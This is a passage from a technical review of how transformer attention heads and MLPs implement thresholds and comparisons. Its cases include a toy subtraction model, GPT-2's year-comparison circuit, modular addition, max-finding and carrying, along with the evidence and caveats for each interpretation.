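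### Replacing the pattern with zeros and ones

If a head acts as a switch, the model should work about as well when the head's attention weights are replaced with exact 0s and 1s. Researchers can give all the weight to the position that already has the highest score, which tests whether the smaller weights matter. Or they can set the weights by a rule, such as "attend to the number from 80 degrees upwards and to the first token below that", which also tests the rule. In a small subtraction model described in a later section, a rule of this kind slightly improved the predictions.

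Agreement averaged over the whole sweep is weak evidence. At 31 of the 40 temperatures from 60 to 99, those outside the range 76 to 84, the real weights are already within 0.1 of 0 or 1, so the replacement can hardly fail. The informative temperatures are 76 to 84, where the later layers might use an intermediate weight.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers, with two layers and one head per layer, on strings of correctly nested brackets. The strings had 20 types of bracket and were nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket, and the second-layer head attends mostly to that bracket. The researchers replaced this head's softmax weights with a weight of 1 on the head's highest-scoring position and 0 elsewhere.

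The researchers compared the original and simplified models on several test sets of 20,000 strings, averaging over three training runs. The original model was always right on the types of bracket structure seen in training and almost always right on new ones. The simplified model matched it closely on both. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original model was only about 75 per cent accurate, and the simplified model did slightly better, especially at the greatest depths.

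This was because in the deeper strings the head often still gave its highest score to the correct bracket, but gave too much weight to others. The 0-or-1 pattern removed that extra weight and some of the model's errors. A researcher who had checked the switch description only on ordinary strings, or even on new structures, would have predicted too few mistakes on deep ones. In the dispersion that Veličković and colleagues described in 2024, the correct item also gets the top score but too little weight, although the cause there is the length of the input.

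Other simplifications erred in the opposite direction. When Friedman and colleagues reduced the head's queries and keys to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar structures. On new structures it did much worse, while the original still got almost everything right. They found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code. When they reduced the queries and keys of one head, apparently an induction head, to 16 dimensions, agreement with the original model on repeated names fell to 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in other programming languages.

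The researchers used small models and simplified one head at a time. They expected that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger discrepancies. A threshold fitted to a step therefore holds for the range and type of input used in the sweep, and needs to be checked again outside it.

### Steering across the threshold

Steering changes an internal feature while the text stays the same. With the invented head, the researcher keeps the prompt at 70 degrees and gradually strengthens the "high temperature" feature in the input to the head's keys. In the QK attribution at 70 degrees, the other terms sum to −0.5, so the number's score should equal the sink's score of 6 when the main pair contributes 6.5. The number's attention weight should pass 10 per cent at a contribution of about 4.3 and 90 per cent at about 8.7. A clear departure from these values would mean that the list of features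 was incomplete.

Kamath and colleagues steered real features in this way. They changed each feature only in the QK circuits of chosen heads, so no other part of the model received the altered feature. In one prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to recall that an aunt's name is Sally. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on the earlier "Sally", the model predicted generic aunts' names instead of repeating "Sally".

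A quantity such as a count may have no single feature that researchers can amplify. Gurnee and colleagues computed the average activation for every number of characters in a line. To make the model treat a line as having c characters, they subtracted the average for the actual count and added the average for c. Repeating this for many values of c let them vary the model's internal count without changing the text.

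A smooth sigmoid under steering shows that the head can threshold the feature, but not that it does so on ordinary text. If the "high temperature" feature is always either absent or at full strength, steering it to intermediate strengths will still produce a sigmoid, even though the model never uses that part of the curve. Interpreting the result therefore also requires knowing how the feature itself responds to the temperature.

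### Steps in accuracy

Some published thresholds are steps in task accuracy as the experimenter varies a setting, such as the number of heads patched. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which outputs that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 when the prompt has a question-and-answer format but answers correctly in a simpler format. Sandoval copied attention from the correct run into the faulty one at layer 10. Copying any 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads corrected the answer every time, while copying 7 or fewer never did. In a separate test, the answer changed once Sandoval had replaced 60 per cent of the attention pattern.

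An abrupt change in accuracy, which Sandoval takes as evidence of "discrete computational modes", can arise without any step inside the model. The model gives each candidate token a score called a logit, and at temperature 0, the setting used here, it always outputs the token with the highest logit. Suppose that the right answer's logit starts 2.25 below the wrong answer's and that each copied head adds 0.3. The right answer is still 0.15 behind after seven heads but 0.15 ahead after eight, so accuracy jumps from 0 to 100 per cent even though every head contributes the same amount. The 60 per cent threshold could have the same explanation, since a logit difference that rises in a straight line from −3 to 2 crosses zero at 60 per cent.

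This simple account would require the even heads to contribute almost equally, which would itself be surprising. Sandoval's explanation is that the model needs five particular features to be active, and that it takes eight heads to guarantee all five. Plotting the logit difference as each head is added would help distinguish the two accounts, since it should jump at the eighth head if Sandoval is right.

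There are also reasons to doubt the result itself. At temperature 0, running the same prompt 1,000 times provides little more evidence than running it once. Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers, but the question-and-answer format produced the error in only two of them, and the intervention repaired one. Sandoval states in one place that all 32 heads are necessary and in another that any eight even heads are enough. Sandoval also claims to have tested every combination of up to 16 even heads and of up to 16 odd heads, 50 times each. That would take about 6.6 million runs, but the reported total is more than 3,000.

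One researcher's informal notes describe a similar curve for a small model that picks the largest of five digits. Removing one head's attention from the answer position to the largest digit reduced accuracy to 64 per cent, and doing the same to another head reduced it to 70 per cent. Restoring just 8 per cent of the original attention in the first head, or about 17 per cent in the second, returned accuracy to its full level. This is weak evidence, but it fits the explanation from logits, in which each input needs a certain contribution from the head before the correct digit has the highest logit, and the accuracy curve shows how many inputs have received enough. Neither this curve nor Sandoval's plots a head's attention or output against a property of the text, so neither is a response curve for a head.

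## Heads with near-constant attention, where the MLP makes the step

When a head's attention is nearly constant, the MLP can make the comparison instead. Researchers have found this in a toy subtraction model and in the way GPT-2 handles dates. In other experiments, they fix the attention weights and measure how much a model can still do.

### The sign of a subtraction

One researcher's informal notes describe a one-layer transformer that solves problems such as 46 − 16 =. The two numbers, a and b, are single tokens from 0 to 99. At the = sign the model predicts + or −, with zero counting as positive, and at the next position it predicts the size of the difference. The model has four attention heads, numbered 0 to 3, and an MLP with 512 neurons.

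At the = sign, head 1 always attends to b and head 2 always attends to a. Head 0 gives b a weight of about 0.6 and a about 0.1, while head 3 does the reverse. Both spread the rest over the minus sign and the = sign. (One position later, heads 0 and 3 switch between the two numbers, as the next section describes.)

Head 1's attention is constant, but it writes a different vector for each value of b. For the neurons that matter here, the amount it contributes to a neuron's input changes roughly in a straight line with b. Head 2 contributes an amount that changes with a at about the same rate, in the opposite direction. The sum is

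input to neuron = m·b − m·a + constant = m(b − a) + constant

Heads 0 and 3 add a weaker pair of terms of the same form. The subtraction happens when the model adds the heads' outputs together, so no individual head compares the two numbers.

Each neuron then applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For neuron 17, the researcher fitted the input as −0.024(a − b) + 0.126, which gives these values:

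| a − b | −60 | −30 | 0 | 5 | 30 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to neuron 17 | 1.57 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.01 | −0.59 | −1.31 |
| Output after ReLU | 1.57 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the important neurons raise the − logit and lower the + logit. They are inactive when a is well above b, and the logits stay at about 20 for + and 0 for −. As b rises above a, the − logit climbs and the + logit falls at the same rate. The model therefore outputs + by default and only detects negative results. When the researcher removed the information about a and b from the token embeddings, the + logit was still higher, at 18.6 against 6.2 for −. Accuracy fell to 50.5 per cent, the share of the 10,000 possible problems in which a is at least as large as b.

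To test this account, the researcher fitted a straight line in a − b to every neuron's input and classed the 270 neurons with slopes steeper than 0.001 as important. The table shows how several changes affect the sign prediction. A lower loss means the model gives more probability to the right answer.

| Change | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.068 | 98.5% |
| The 270 important neurons set to zero | 3.79 | 12.7% |
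| The other 242 neurons set to zero | 0.069 | 98.5% |
| Every neuron's input replaced by its linear fit | 0.080 | 97.9% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, because the model still predicts the sign almost as well when the replacement discards everything in the neurons' inputs except a linear function of a − b. The 12.7 per cent accuracy after zeroing the neurons is harder to interpret. A model that always answered + would score 50.5 per cent, so zeroing the neurons must have done more than remove information about the sign, and it probably also disrupted the default.

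The MLP itself produces a hinge, flat on one side and sloping on the other. The step appears when the − logit overtakes the + logit and the final softmax turns their difference into probabilities. This model uses the MLP, although a logit difference without a hinge could also cross zero at the right place. The researcher checked that the heads' direct contribution to the logits is negligible.

The notes describe the algorithm as two logits that are flat until b exceeds a and then start to slope. This can't be quite right near the threshold, because the + logit is at least 12 points higher on the flat stretch, yet the − logit has to be higher as soon as b exceeds a by 1. Neuron 17 may explain this, since its input is already positive when a is still up to 5 larger than b. If other neurons behave similarly, the two logits approach each other before a and b are equal.

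In later notes on the same model, the researcher reported fixing a bug in the calculation of how each head affects the neurons. This casts doubt on the figures for individual heads, such as a straight line explaining 97 per cent of the variation in head 1's contribution to neuron 17 but only 53 per cent for head 3's. The experiments in the table use the neurons' measured inputs, so they don't depend on that calculation. The evidence that the neurons receive a linear function of a − b is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much of it each head supplies.

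### Later years in GPT-2 small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found a similar arrangement in GPT-2 small. They gave the model prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at the probabilities of the two-digit tokens that could follow. Any number above 32 is a sensible continuation.

Over 10,000 prompts with different nouns and years, the total probability of years after the start year exceeded that of the remaining years by 81.7 percentage points on average. The model also made a sharp cut at the start year, with the year just after it on average 6 percentage points more probable than the year just before it.

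Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find the components responsible. Path patching is a form of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another but leaves the first component's other effects unchanged. They took the replacement activations from prompts whose start year ended in 01. A component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 would then raise the probability of years after 01, and the score would fall.

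This search found a circuit made up of seven of the model's 144 heads and the MLPs in the last four of its 12 layers (numbered 8 to 11 in the paper). When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the score was 72.7 points, about nine-tenths of the original. When the circuit received 01 and the rest received the real year, the score was −36.6 points.

At the last position, the heads in the circuit attend to the two digits of the start year. To see what they write there, Hanna and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the matrix that turns the model's final residual stream into logits. For a prompt with start year 32, the resulting value is highest for the token 32, and the same pattern holds across start years. So the heads copy the start year, with no sign of a comparison in their output. The paper doesn't plot the heads' attention weights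 against the start year, so the claim that these weights are nearly constant is an inference from this regular output.

MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after the start year, whatever the start year is. MLP 11 raises only about the first 50 of those years, which limits how long the war can last. MLP 8 acts mostly through the other three MLPs. Giving it the start year 01 on its direct path to the logits lowered the score by 14 per cent, compared with 39 per cent on its paths through the later MLPs.

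Making this cut takes several neurons. Each neuron has a fixed list of tokens that it raises or lowers, and its activation only scales the whole list, so one neuron alone can't move the boundary as the start year changes. Suppose, as an invented example, that three neurons lower all years up to 20, 40 and 60, and that each becomes active when the start year passes its own number. With a start year of 50, the first two are active. They lower the years up to 20 twice and the years from 21 to 40 once, and leave later years unchanged. With more neurons, the boundary would follow the start year more closely. Hanna and colleagues found that the ten most important of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons add up to a rough version of greater-than, and that including more makes it sharper.

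Results on other prompts support this division of labour between heads and MLPs. When the text reads "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where YY is the year's last two digits, the right answer is an earlier year, but GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and predicts later ones. Although the heads deliver the year correctly, the MLPs cause the error by applying greater-than where the sentence calls for less-than.

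It is less clear which representation of the year the MLPs use. The heads' outputs are ordered by year, which would suit comparing years, but removing the dimensions that carry this ordering hardly changed the model's performance. Removing all the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the score only from 81.7 to 64.7 points. Hanna and colleagues left open whether the MLPs compare quantities or look up memorised answers for each start year.

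The interpretability company Goodfire later studied this task with a newer method in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small. The transcoder approximates the model's MLPs with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers selected features using one prompt, with start year 1711, and then varied the year.

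Several features favour large numbers, but some of them hardly respond to the start year. One of the most influential raises 62 even when the war starts in 1790. Another contributes only when the start year is between 6 and 14, and it raises end years from about 10 to 30. If the model has many such narrow features, together they would resemble a lookup table more than a general comparison. But the features were chosen with a single prompt, which favours those that suit that prompt's year. The transcoder also reproduces the model only roughly, and it replaces only the MLPs, so the study is not a new test of what the heads do.

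### Modular addition with fixed weights

In the subtraction model and GPT-2 small, training could have produced heads that switch. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, so that the result wraps around to 0 after 58. In one version, they removed the possibility of switching by giving every position the same attention regardless of the input. Such a head can only add up or average what it reads, so any nonlinear step in combining the two numbers has to happen in the MLP.

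The network learned to place the numbers on circles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the average of the positions of 2 and 4 points towards 3, and doubling that angle gives their sum, 6. The average for 8 and 10 points towards 9, and doubling that angle gives 18, which is also 6 modulo 12. All pairs with the same sum have averages on a single line through the centre. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the network has to determine which slice of the disc the average lies in.

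In symbols, let w be the angle between neighbouring numbers. The average of the two points is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The MLP has to double the angle w(a + b)/2. It can do so approximately because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLUs make an absolute value: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each ReLU has its hinge at zero and so separates one side of a line through the centre from the other. The logit for a candidate answer c is then approximately

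|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is largest at the right answer. The first is a side effect of averaging, and it is zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7 on a clock, because their average is the centre. Using several circles with different spacings compensates for this. The trained model was right on 32.8 per cent of problems with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. For each of the three circles, the formula with both factors explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the logits, while the Clock algorithm's formula, which lacks the first factor, explained about 75 per cent.

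The Clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had found in transformers with ordinary attention, adds the two angles by multiplying sines and cosines. A head can multiply if its attention weights depend on one part of the input and its values on another, but not if its weights are fixed. When Zhong and colleagues trained networks with varying mixtures of fixed and learned attention, those with mostly fixed attention tended to learn Pizza and those with mostly learned attention Clock. The change was sharp, but it occurred across networks with different training settings, not across inputs. Both kinds of network reached 100 per cent accuracy.

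Later work has questioned parts of this account. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the angle doubling by listing the MLP's outputs for every input, and sets out to explain how the MLP doubles the angle. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compares fixed and learned attention again, also modulo 59, and treats the two labels as claims about what the networks learn. Neither point affects the result that a network with constant attention can learn the task, since that follows from the network's accuracy.

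### Replacing learned attention with an average

A model trained with fixed attention can adapt to it during training. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the attention of an already trained model becomes constant. They used BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three families of text encoders that predate current chatbots. They replaced each head's attention pattern with its average over many texts, so that it was the same for every input. Then they froze the model and trained a small classifier on its internal vectors for each of six language tasks.

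Fixing every head's attention pattern lowered scores by 8 per cent on average. Fixing only the half of the heads that seemed to rely least on varying attention made little difference, and some scores rose. The models that initially performed best lost the most.

Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The paper reports a largest drop of 20 per cent, but its scores for the smaller RoBERTa fall by about a third on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. The table compares fixing all of that model's attention patterns with setting them to zero, which removes the heads' outputs.

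| Task | Original | Average patterns | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Named entities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

For named entities, the model needs the information that heads bring from other positions, but a fixed choice of positions is mostly enough. On CoLA, the model also needs the choice of positions to depend on the input. The newly trained classifier on top of the model may make up for some of the damage, so these scores don't directly measure what the original model relied on.

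Recent experiments have moved to models that predict the next token. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) tests transformers with fixed random attention. It attributes most of their disadvantage to their inability to form induction heads, whose attention has to depend on the tokens. In *Deconstructing Attention* (2025), a 500-million-parameter model with a relaxed form of attention throughout had a perplexity of 79.9 on a Wikipedia test, against 38.1 for standard attention. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A hybrid configuration predicted about as well as the standard model across the tasks tested.

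In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026), Li, Tai and colleagues come closest to repeating Hassid and colleagues' experiment on such models. Halfway through training, they selected the quarter of heads whose attention varied least between texts and fixed each one's pattern at its average. The rest of the model continued to train, including the value and output matrices of the fixed heads. Final perplexity was 0.77 per cent higher than with ordinary attention in a model with 124 million parameters, and 0.51 per cent higher in one with a billion. Both models are small by current standards, and both could adapt to the fixed patterns during the second half of training.

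The fixed patterns have a simple form. Each is well approximated by

weight from position i on position j ∝ exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j))

Here α(j) is a preference for certain positions, such as an attention sink at the start, and ρ(i − j) is a preference for certain distances. The tokens themselves don't appear in the formula.

### Near-constant attention and importance

Heads with near-constant attention can still be useful to a model. Li and colleagues compared fixing the attention patterns of low-variance heads with removing those heads. After the same amount of training data, the models with fixed patterns had lower perplexity. Removing heads saves more computation, so the pruned models did better in the first comparison at equal training time, but the models with fixed patterns did better when initial training was longer.

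Removing the heads whose outputs had the least estimated effect on the model's loss did better than both, with lower perplexity for equal data and for equal time. Li and colleagues conclude that low variance identifies heads whose weights can be fixed, but not necessarily heads the model can do without.

The variance score also depends on how widely a head spreads its attention. If a head with 4,096 tokens to attend to moves all its weight from one token to another, the squared differences between its old and new weights add up to 2. If it moves its weight from an even spread over the first half of the text to an even spread over the second half, they add up to about 0.001, although it now attends to entirely different tokens. A head can therefore score low because its attention is diffuse, even if it isn't constant. The selected heads did have more diffuse attention than other heads in the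 same layers. But even after allowing for this and for the layer, holding attention fixed tended to do less harm in heads with lower variance.

To find out why a near-constant head matters, a researcher can fix its attention pattern in one run and remove its output in another. If only removing the output hurts performance, the model depends on what the head copies, but not on the head's attention adapting to each of those inputs. The seven heads in GPT-2 small would probably give this result across start years, since the year is always in the same place in the prompt. If the year were elsewhere in the text, a head with the fixed pattern would copy the wrong word.

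Attention plots can be especially uninformative on their own when a sink takes most of the weight. *All for One* (2025), a study of mental arithmetic in Llama models, plots the attention of the heads that consistently predicted the right answer. It finds no interpretable pattern apart from heavy attention to the start-of-text token. Since sinks usually contribute little to a head's output, the useful information may come through the small weights on other tokens, which such a plot barely shows.

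A small sample can also make a head look constant. Li and colleagues computed their averages from 32 stretches of text. A head that responds to a rare phrase would look constant in a sample without that phrase. Fixing its pattern would hardly affect average perplexity, even if doing so removed the response.

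## Heads that switch between numbers in subtraction, maximum and carrying

In the small subtraction model, the MLP does the comparison at the = sign, but one position later two heads switch their attention completely from one number to the other. A head can switch like this because its own attention scores compare the numbers, or because it responds to the result of an earlier comparison. There are examples of both across models trained to subtract, find the largest number in a list or carry in addition, along with heads that only move a result to where an MLP uses it.

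### Reading the sign in subtraction

Once the subtraction model has written + or −, it predicts the size of the difference, and its four heads change roles. Heads 1 and 2, which attend to b and a at the = sign, now spread their attention roughly evenly over the problem and contribute little. Heads 0 and 3 each attend to a single number. In later notes, the researcher summarises their attention weights at the sign's position as follows:

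head 3 on a = head 0 on b = 1 if the sign is +, and 0 if it is −

head 3 on b = head 0 on a = 0 if the sign is +, and 1 if it is −

Head 3 therefore attends to the larger number and head 0 to the smaller, as two problems with the same numbers show.

| Problem | Sign written | Head 3 attends to | Head 0 attends to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 − 16 = | + | 46, the first number | 16, the second number | 30 |
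| 16 − 46 = | − | 46, the second number | 16, the first number | 30 |

To test the rule, the researcher replaced the real weights of heads 0 and 3 with these 0s and 1s and set the attention of heads 1 and 2 to zero. Over all 10,000 problems, the loss fell from 0.0181 to 0.0168, so the attention that the rule leaves out was slightly harmful.

In both problems the MLP receives 46 through head 3 and 16 through head 0, so it can use one procedure for positive and negative results. The researcher checked this by fitting a formula to each neuron's input, using only problems with a first number of at least 50 and a second number below 50. For each problem with a negative result, the researcher used the formula's value for the reversed problem, such as 33 − 10 in place of 10 − 33. When these values replaced the real inputs, the model still got 99.92 per cent of the differences right, compared with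 99.94 per cent originally.

The fitted formula is a straight line in a − b plus one wave in a and one in b. After the ReLU, the neurons' outputs contain products of the two waves, which depend partly on a − b:

cos(wa) × cos(wb) = ½ cos(w(a − b)) + ½ cos(w(a + b))

The a + b part would have to cancel when summed over many neurons, which the researcher did not test. This stage of the account is also less secure numerically, because replacing the neurons' outputs with a first approximation of this form cut accuracy to 19.79 per cent. Accuracy returned to 98.79 per cent only after the researcher multiplied the product term by 2π. The researcher was about 85 per cent confident in the overall algorithm.

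On this account, heads 0 and 3 depend on a comparison that the model made one position earlier. In a one-layer model, the heads read the residual stream before the MLP adds to it, so they cannot access what the MLP computed at the = sign. The result can reach them only through the + or − that the model wrote, which determines the query at the next position. If the model writes the wrong sign, both heads should attend to the wrong numbers.

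The researcher's test used correctly signed problems, though, in which the sign always agrees with the order of the numbers. The test therefore can't rule out that head 3 ignores the sign and simply gives higher scores to larger numbers, since that could produce almost the same pattern. A direct test would put a minus sign after "46 − 16 =". Head 3's attention should move to 16 if the head uses the sign, and stay on 46 if it compares the numbers.

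Work on larger numbers supports the first explanation. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) examines models that subtract multi-digit numbers, where the sign affects the whole answer: 325 − 129 is written +196, but 325 − 329 is written −004. Later positions attend to the sign in the answer, even though the models have already computed whether the result is negative by the = sign and later positions could use that internal result.

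### Finding the largest number

A head can also compare the numbers itself. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models each have one layer, one head and no MLP, and their accuracy averages 99.92 per cent.

The attention score of a number depends almost entirely on its size. It rises by about 1.236 per unit, regardless of which number is in the last position, where the query comes from. The order of the list hardly matters, since removing the effect of position on the scores changed accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. The OV circuit copies the number the head attends to by raising that number's logit.

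The difference between two numbers appears only in the softmax, which turns their scores into a sigmoid of a − b with a gain of 1.236. The sigmoid rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a difference of about 3.6. That step is sharp compared with the full range of differences, from −63 to 63, but too gradual to separate neighbouring numbers cleanly. The table applies the average gain to two kinds of list.

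| Lead of the largest number | Weight on it with one close rival | Weight on it with three equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The model can still answer correctly when the head divides its attention, because the output is the number with the highest logit. In the matrix that describes the copying, a number's effect on its own logit is on average 21.7 points higher than its effect on another number's. If the list contains 50, one 49 and two much smaller numbers, the logit of 50 is about 12 points higher than that of 49. For the list 50, 49, 49, 49, the lead shrinks to about 1.5 points, small enough for other parts of the model to overturn.

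This worst case also shows that the gain limits how long the list can be. The largest number outweighs k copies of the number just below it only if the gain exceeds ln k. This threshold is 1.10 for three copies, just under the measured average gain of 1.236, but 1.39 for four. A head with that average gain would give more total weight to four 49s than to one 50. The loss of accuracy that Veličković and colleagues found on long lists has a similar cause.

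The maximum head differs most clearly from head 3 in the subtraction model when a is close to b. With two competing numbers, the maximum head's weight on a rises from 0.23 to 0.50 to 0.77 as a − b goes from −1 to 0 to 1. Under the sign rule, the weight jumps from 0 to 1 because there is no token between − and +. A gradual step suggests that the head itself compares the numbers, but a sharp step doesn't rule this out, because a high enough gain also makes the step sharp.

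### Sorting a list

To find the maximum, a head needs attention scores that depend only on the numbers in the list. To sort a list in ascending order, it also has to take into account the last number the model wrote. After the model writes 12, for example, the head should find the smallest number above 12, even if the list contains smaller ones.

One scoring rule that would work on a list without repeats is

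score of j = −(j − q) if j is greater than q, and −100 otherwise

where q is the last number written. With the list 5, 12, 31, 34 and q = 12, the scores of 31 and 34 are −19 and −22, so 31 gets about 95 per cent of the weight. The numbers 5 and 12 get practically none. When q reaches 31, the head moves to 34. Plotted against q, the weight on 31 is a window that opens at 12 and closes at 31. As with the maximum, close values blur the choice: if the list contained 32 instead of 34, the weight on 31 would be only 73 per cent.

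This invented rule compares q and j in the QK circuit. The score changes abruptly at j = q, before softmax is applied. A one-layer model could learn this jump because it learns a separate vector for each number token, which lets the dot products between queries and keys act as a lookup table over pairs of numbers. The size of the vectors limits how accurately the head can reproduce the table. In the maximum models, by contrast, the scores rise gradually and softmax produces the step.

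### What compact proofs can guarantee

Gross and colleagues used the maximum models to test whether understanding a head makes it possible to prove how accurate the whole model is. Each proof combines a calculation on the trained weights with an argument that the result can't exceed the model's true accuracy on random lists. They aimed for a high guaranteed accuracy from a short calculation.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
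|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only simplified lists | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also group small numbers together | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also approximate the scores by size alone | 67.5% | 4 million |

The first method runs the model on all 16.8 million lists and needs no understanding of the head. The second uses the structure of attention to check only lists with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. Because of a property of softmax called convexity, if the model is right on every simplified list built from the numbers in a given list, it is also right on that list. The second method takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

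The shorter proofs rely on attention scores rising with a number's size and hardly depending on the query. The head gives little weight to numbers far enough below the maximum, so the proof can assume the most harmful contribution from any number in that range instead of checking every combination. This saves work, but the assumed worst cases may never occur together. That pessimism is why a proof can guarantee only 70 per cent accuracy when the models' actual accuracy is 99.92 per cent.

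The guarantees weakened when Gross and colleagues applied worst-case assumptions to several parts of the model at once. Describing the final table of scores by size alone leaves only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix used to produce the table in the same way, the possible errors multiplied and the guarantee became worthless. They also found no efficient shortcut for the OV circuit, even though its copying behaviour is easy to describe.

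Among the shorter proofs, the guaranteed accuracy was generally higher for models whose scores came closer to depending only on the size of the numbers. A proof can therefore measure the accuracy of an explanation as well as that of the model. The results cover only lists of the lengths the models trained on, with numbers drawn with equal probability.

Researchers have since proved guarantees for models that do modular addition and more general group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the need to write such proofs by hand as the main obstacle to applying them to larger models. It explores constructing the proofs with a crosscoder, a trained set of features shared across a model's layers.

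### Carrying a one

Addition involves a threshold at 10. In 238 + 147, the units digits sum to 15, so the tens digit of the answer rises from 7 to 8. The model has to compare the units sum with 10 and use the result at a different position.

As in the modular addition networks, a head with fixed attention can only add up what it reads. If it reads two digits x and y directly, its output in any direction has the form u(x) + v(y). To signal a carry, this output would have to be 0 for the pairs (0, 0), (9, 0) and (0, 9), and 1 for (9, 9). But

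u(9) + v(9) = [u(9) + v(0)] + [u(0) + v(9)] − [u(0) + v(0)] = 0 + 0 − 0 = 0

The output can rise gradually with the sum, but it can't jump from one constant value to another at 10. Either the attention weights must depend on the digits, or a later component must produce the step.

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sums of two three-digit numbers. Unlike in a typical language model, every position can attend to every other, and the model predicts all three answer digits at once. In the first layer, each digit attends to the digit in the same place in the other number. The residual stream already holds the position's own digit, so adding the head's output combines the two digits. When Kruthoff removed what the residual stream already held, average accuracy fell from 100 to 13 per cent.

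Kruthoff plotted the first layer's activations along the directions in which they vary most. The main direction separates digit sums below 10 from those of 10 or more. This separation is visible after the heads and becomes tighter after the MLP, which also separates out sums of exactly 9. This is consistent with the heads combining the digits and the MLP sharpening the distinction.

In the second layer, one head, which Kruthoff calls the decision head, brings in information about the digit pair to the right, whose sum determines whether a carry is needed. The final MLP then adds the carried one. The table shows the percentage of answer digits that were correct after Kruthoff set either component's output to zero, averaged over six training runs.

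| Where a carry is due | Hundreds, no decision head | Tens, no decision head | Hundreds, no final MLP | Tens, no final MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 52 | 31 | 90 | 95 |
| Hundreds only | 100 | 49 | 14 | 99 |
| Tens only | 58 | 100 | 89 | 10 |
| Both, tens digits sum to 10 or more | 100 | 100 | 14 | 1 |
| Both, tens digits sum to 9 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 0 |

Without the decision head, the models never miss a carry that is due, but they often add one where none is due. For example, in sums without any carry, the hundreds digit is right 52 per cent of the time and one too high the other 48 per cent. Without the MLP, the models are mostly right where no carry is due, but where one is due their answers are usually one too low. In one model, removing about 86 of the MLP's 128 neurons stopped all carrying and left the other digits correct.

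The figures near 50 per cent are averages over runs that differ widely. Kruthoff gives a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points between runs, so some models must almost always add the unneeded 1 and others almost never. Zeroing the head may put the MLP's input on the "carry" side of its threshold in some runs but not in others. Replacing the head's output with its output from another sum, instead of with zero, would test this.

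Despite its name, the decision head need not make a decision. The first layer has already compared each digit sum with 10, so the head mainly transports the result. When a carry passes through a column that sums to 9, the model does have to combine two results, but even this doesn't require the head's attention to switch. Suppose that the first layer assigns each column a 0 if its digits sum to 8 or less, a 1 if they sum to 9 and a 2 if they sum to 10 or more. A head that always gives the tens column twice the weight of the units column would deliver a total proportional to

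2 × (tens value) + (units value)

The total is at least 4 when the hundreds digit needs a carry and at most 3 otherwise, so an MLP could place its threshold between 3 and 4. This is one possible arrangement, not Kruthoff's description of the trained models, whose attention patterns vary somewhat with the type of sum.

Not all models have a single decision head either. In three-layer models, removing any one head from the last two layers had no significant effect, which suggests that the decision is spread across several heads. The final MLP still added the one. In a two-layer model that generates the answer from left to right, Kruthoff again found a single decision head, and removing it made the model add a one everywhere.

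### Long carries

The earlier paper *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studied a one-layer model that adds five-digit numbers and writes the answer from left to right. Its three heads attend to successive digit pairs in a fixed order. When the model calculates the thousands digit, one head attends to the thousands pair, another to the hundreds pair and the third to the tens pair. The pair a head attends to depends on the position in the answer, so these heads don't switch according to the size of the digits.

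Ablation supports this division of work between heads. Replacing the output of the head that reads the main pair with its average raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports the same separation between heads that add the digits and heads that use the carry, also in a model for five-digit addition.

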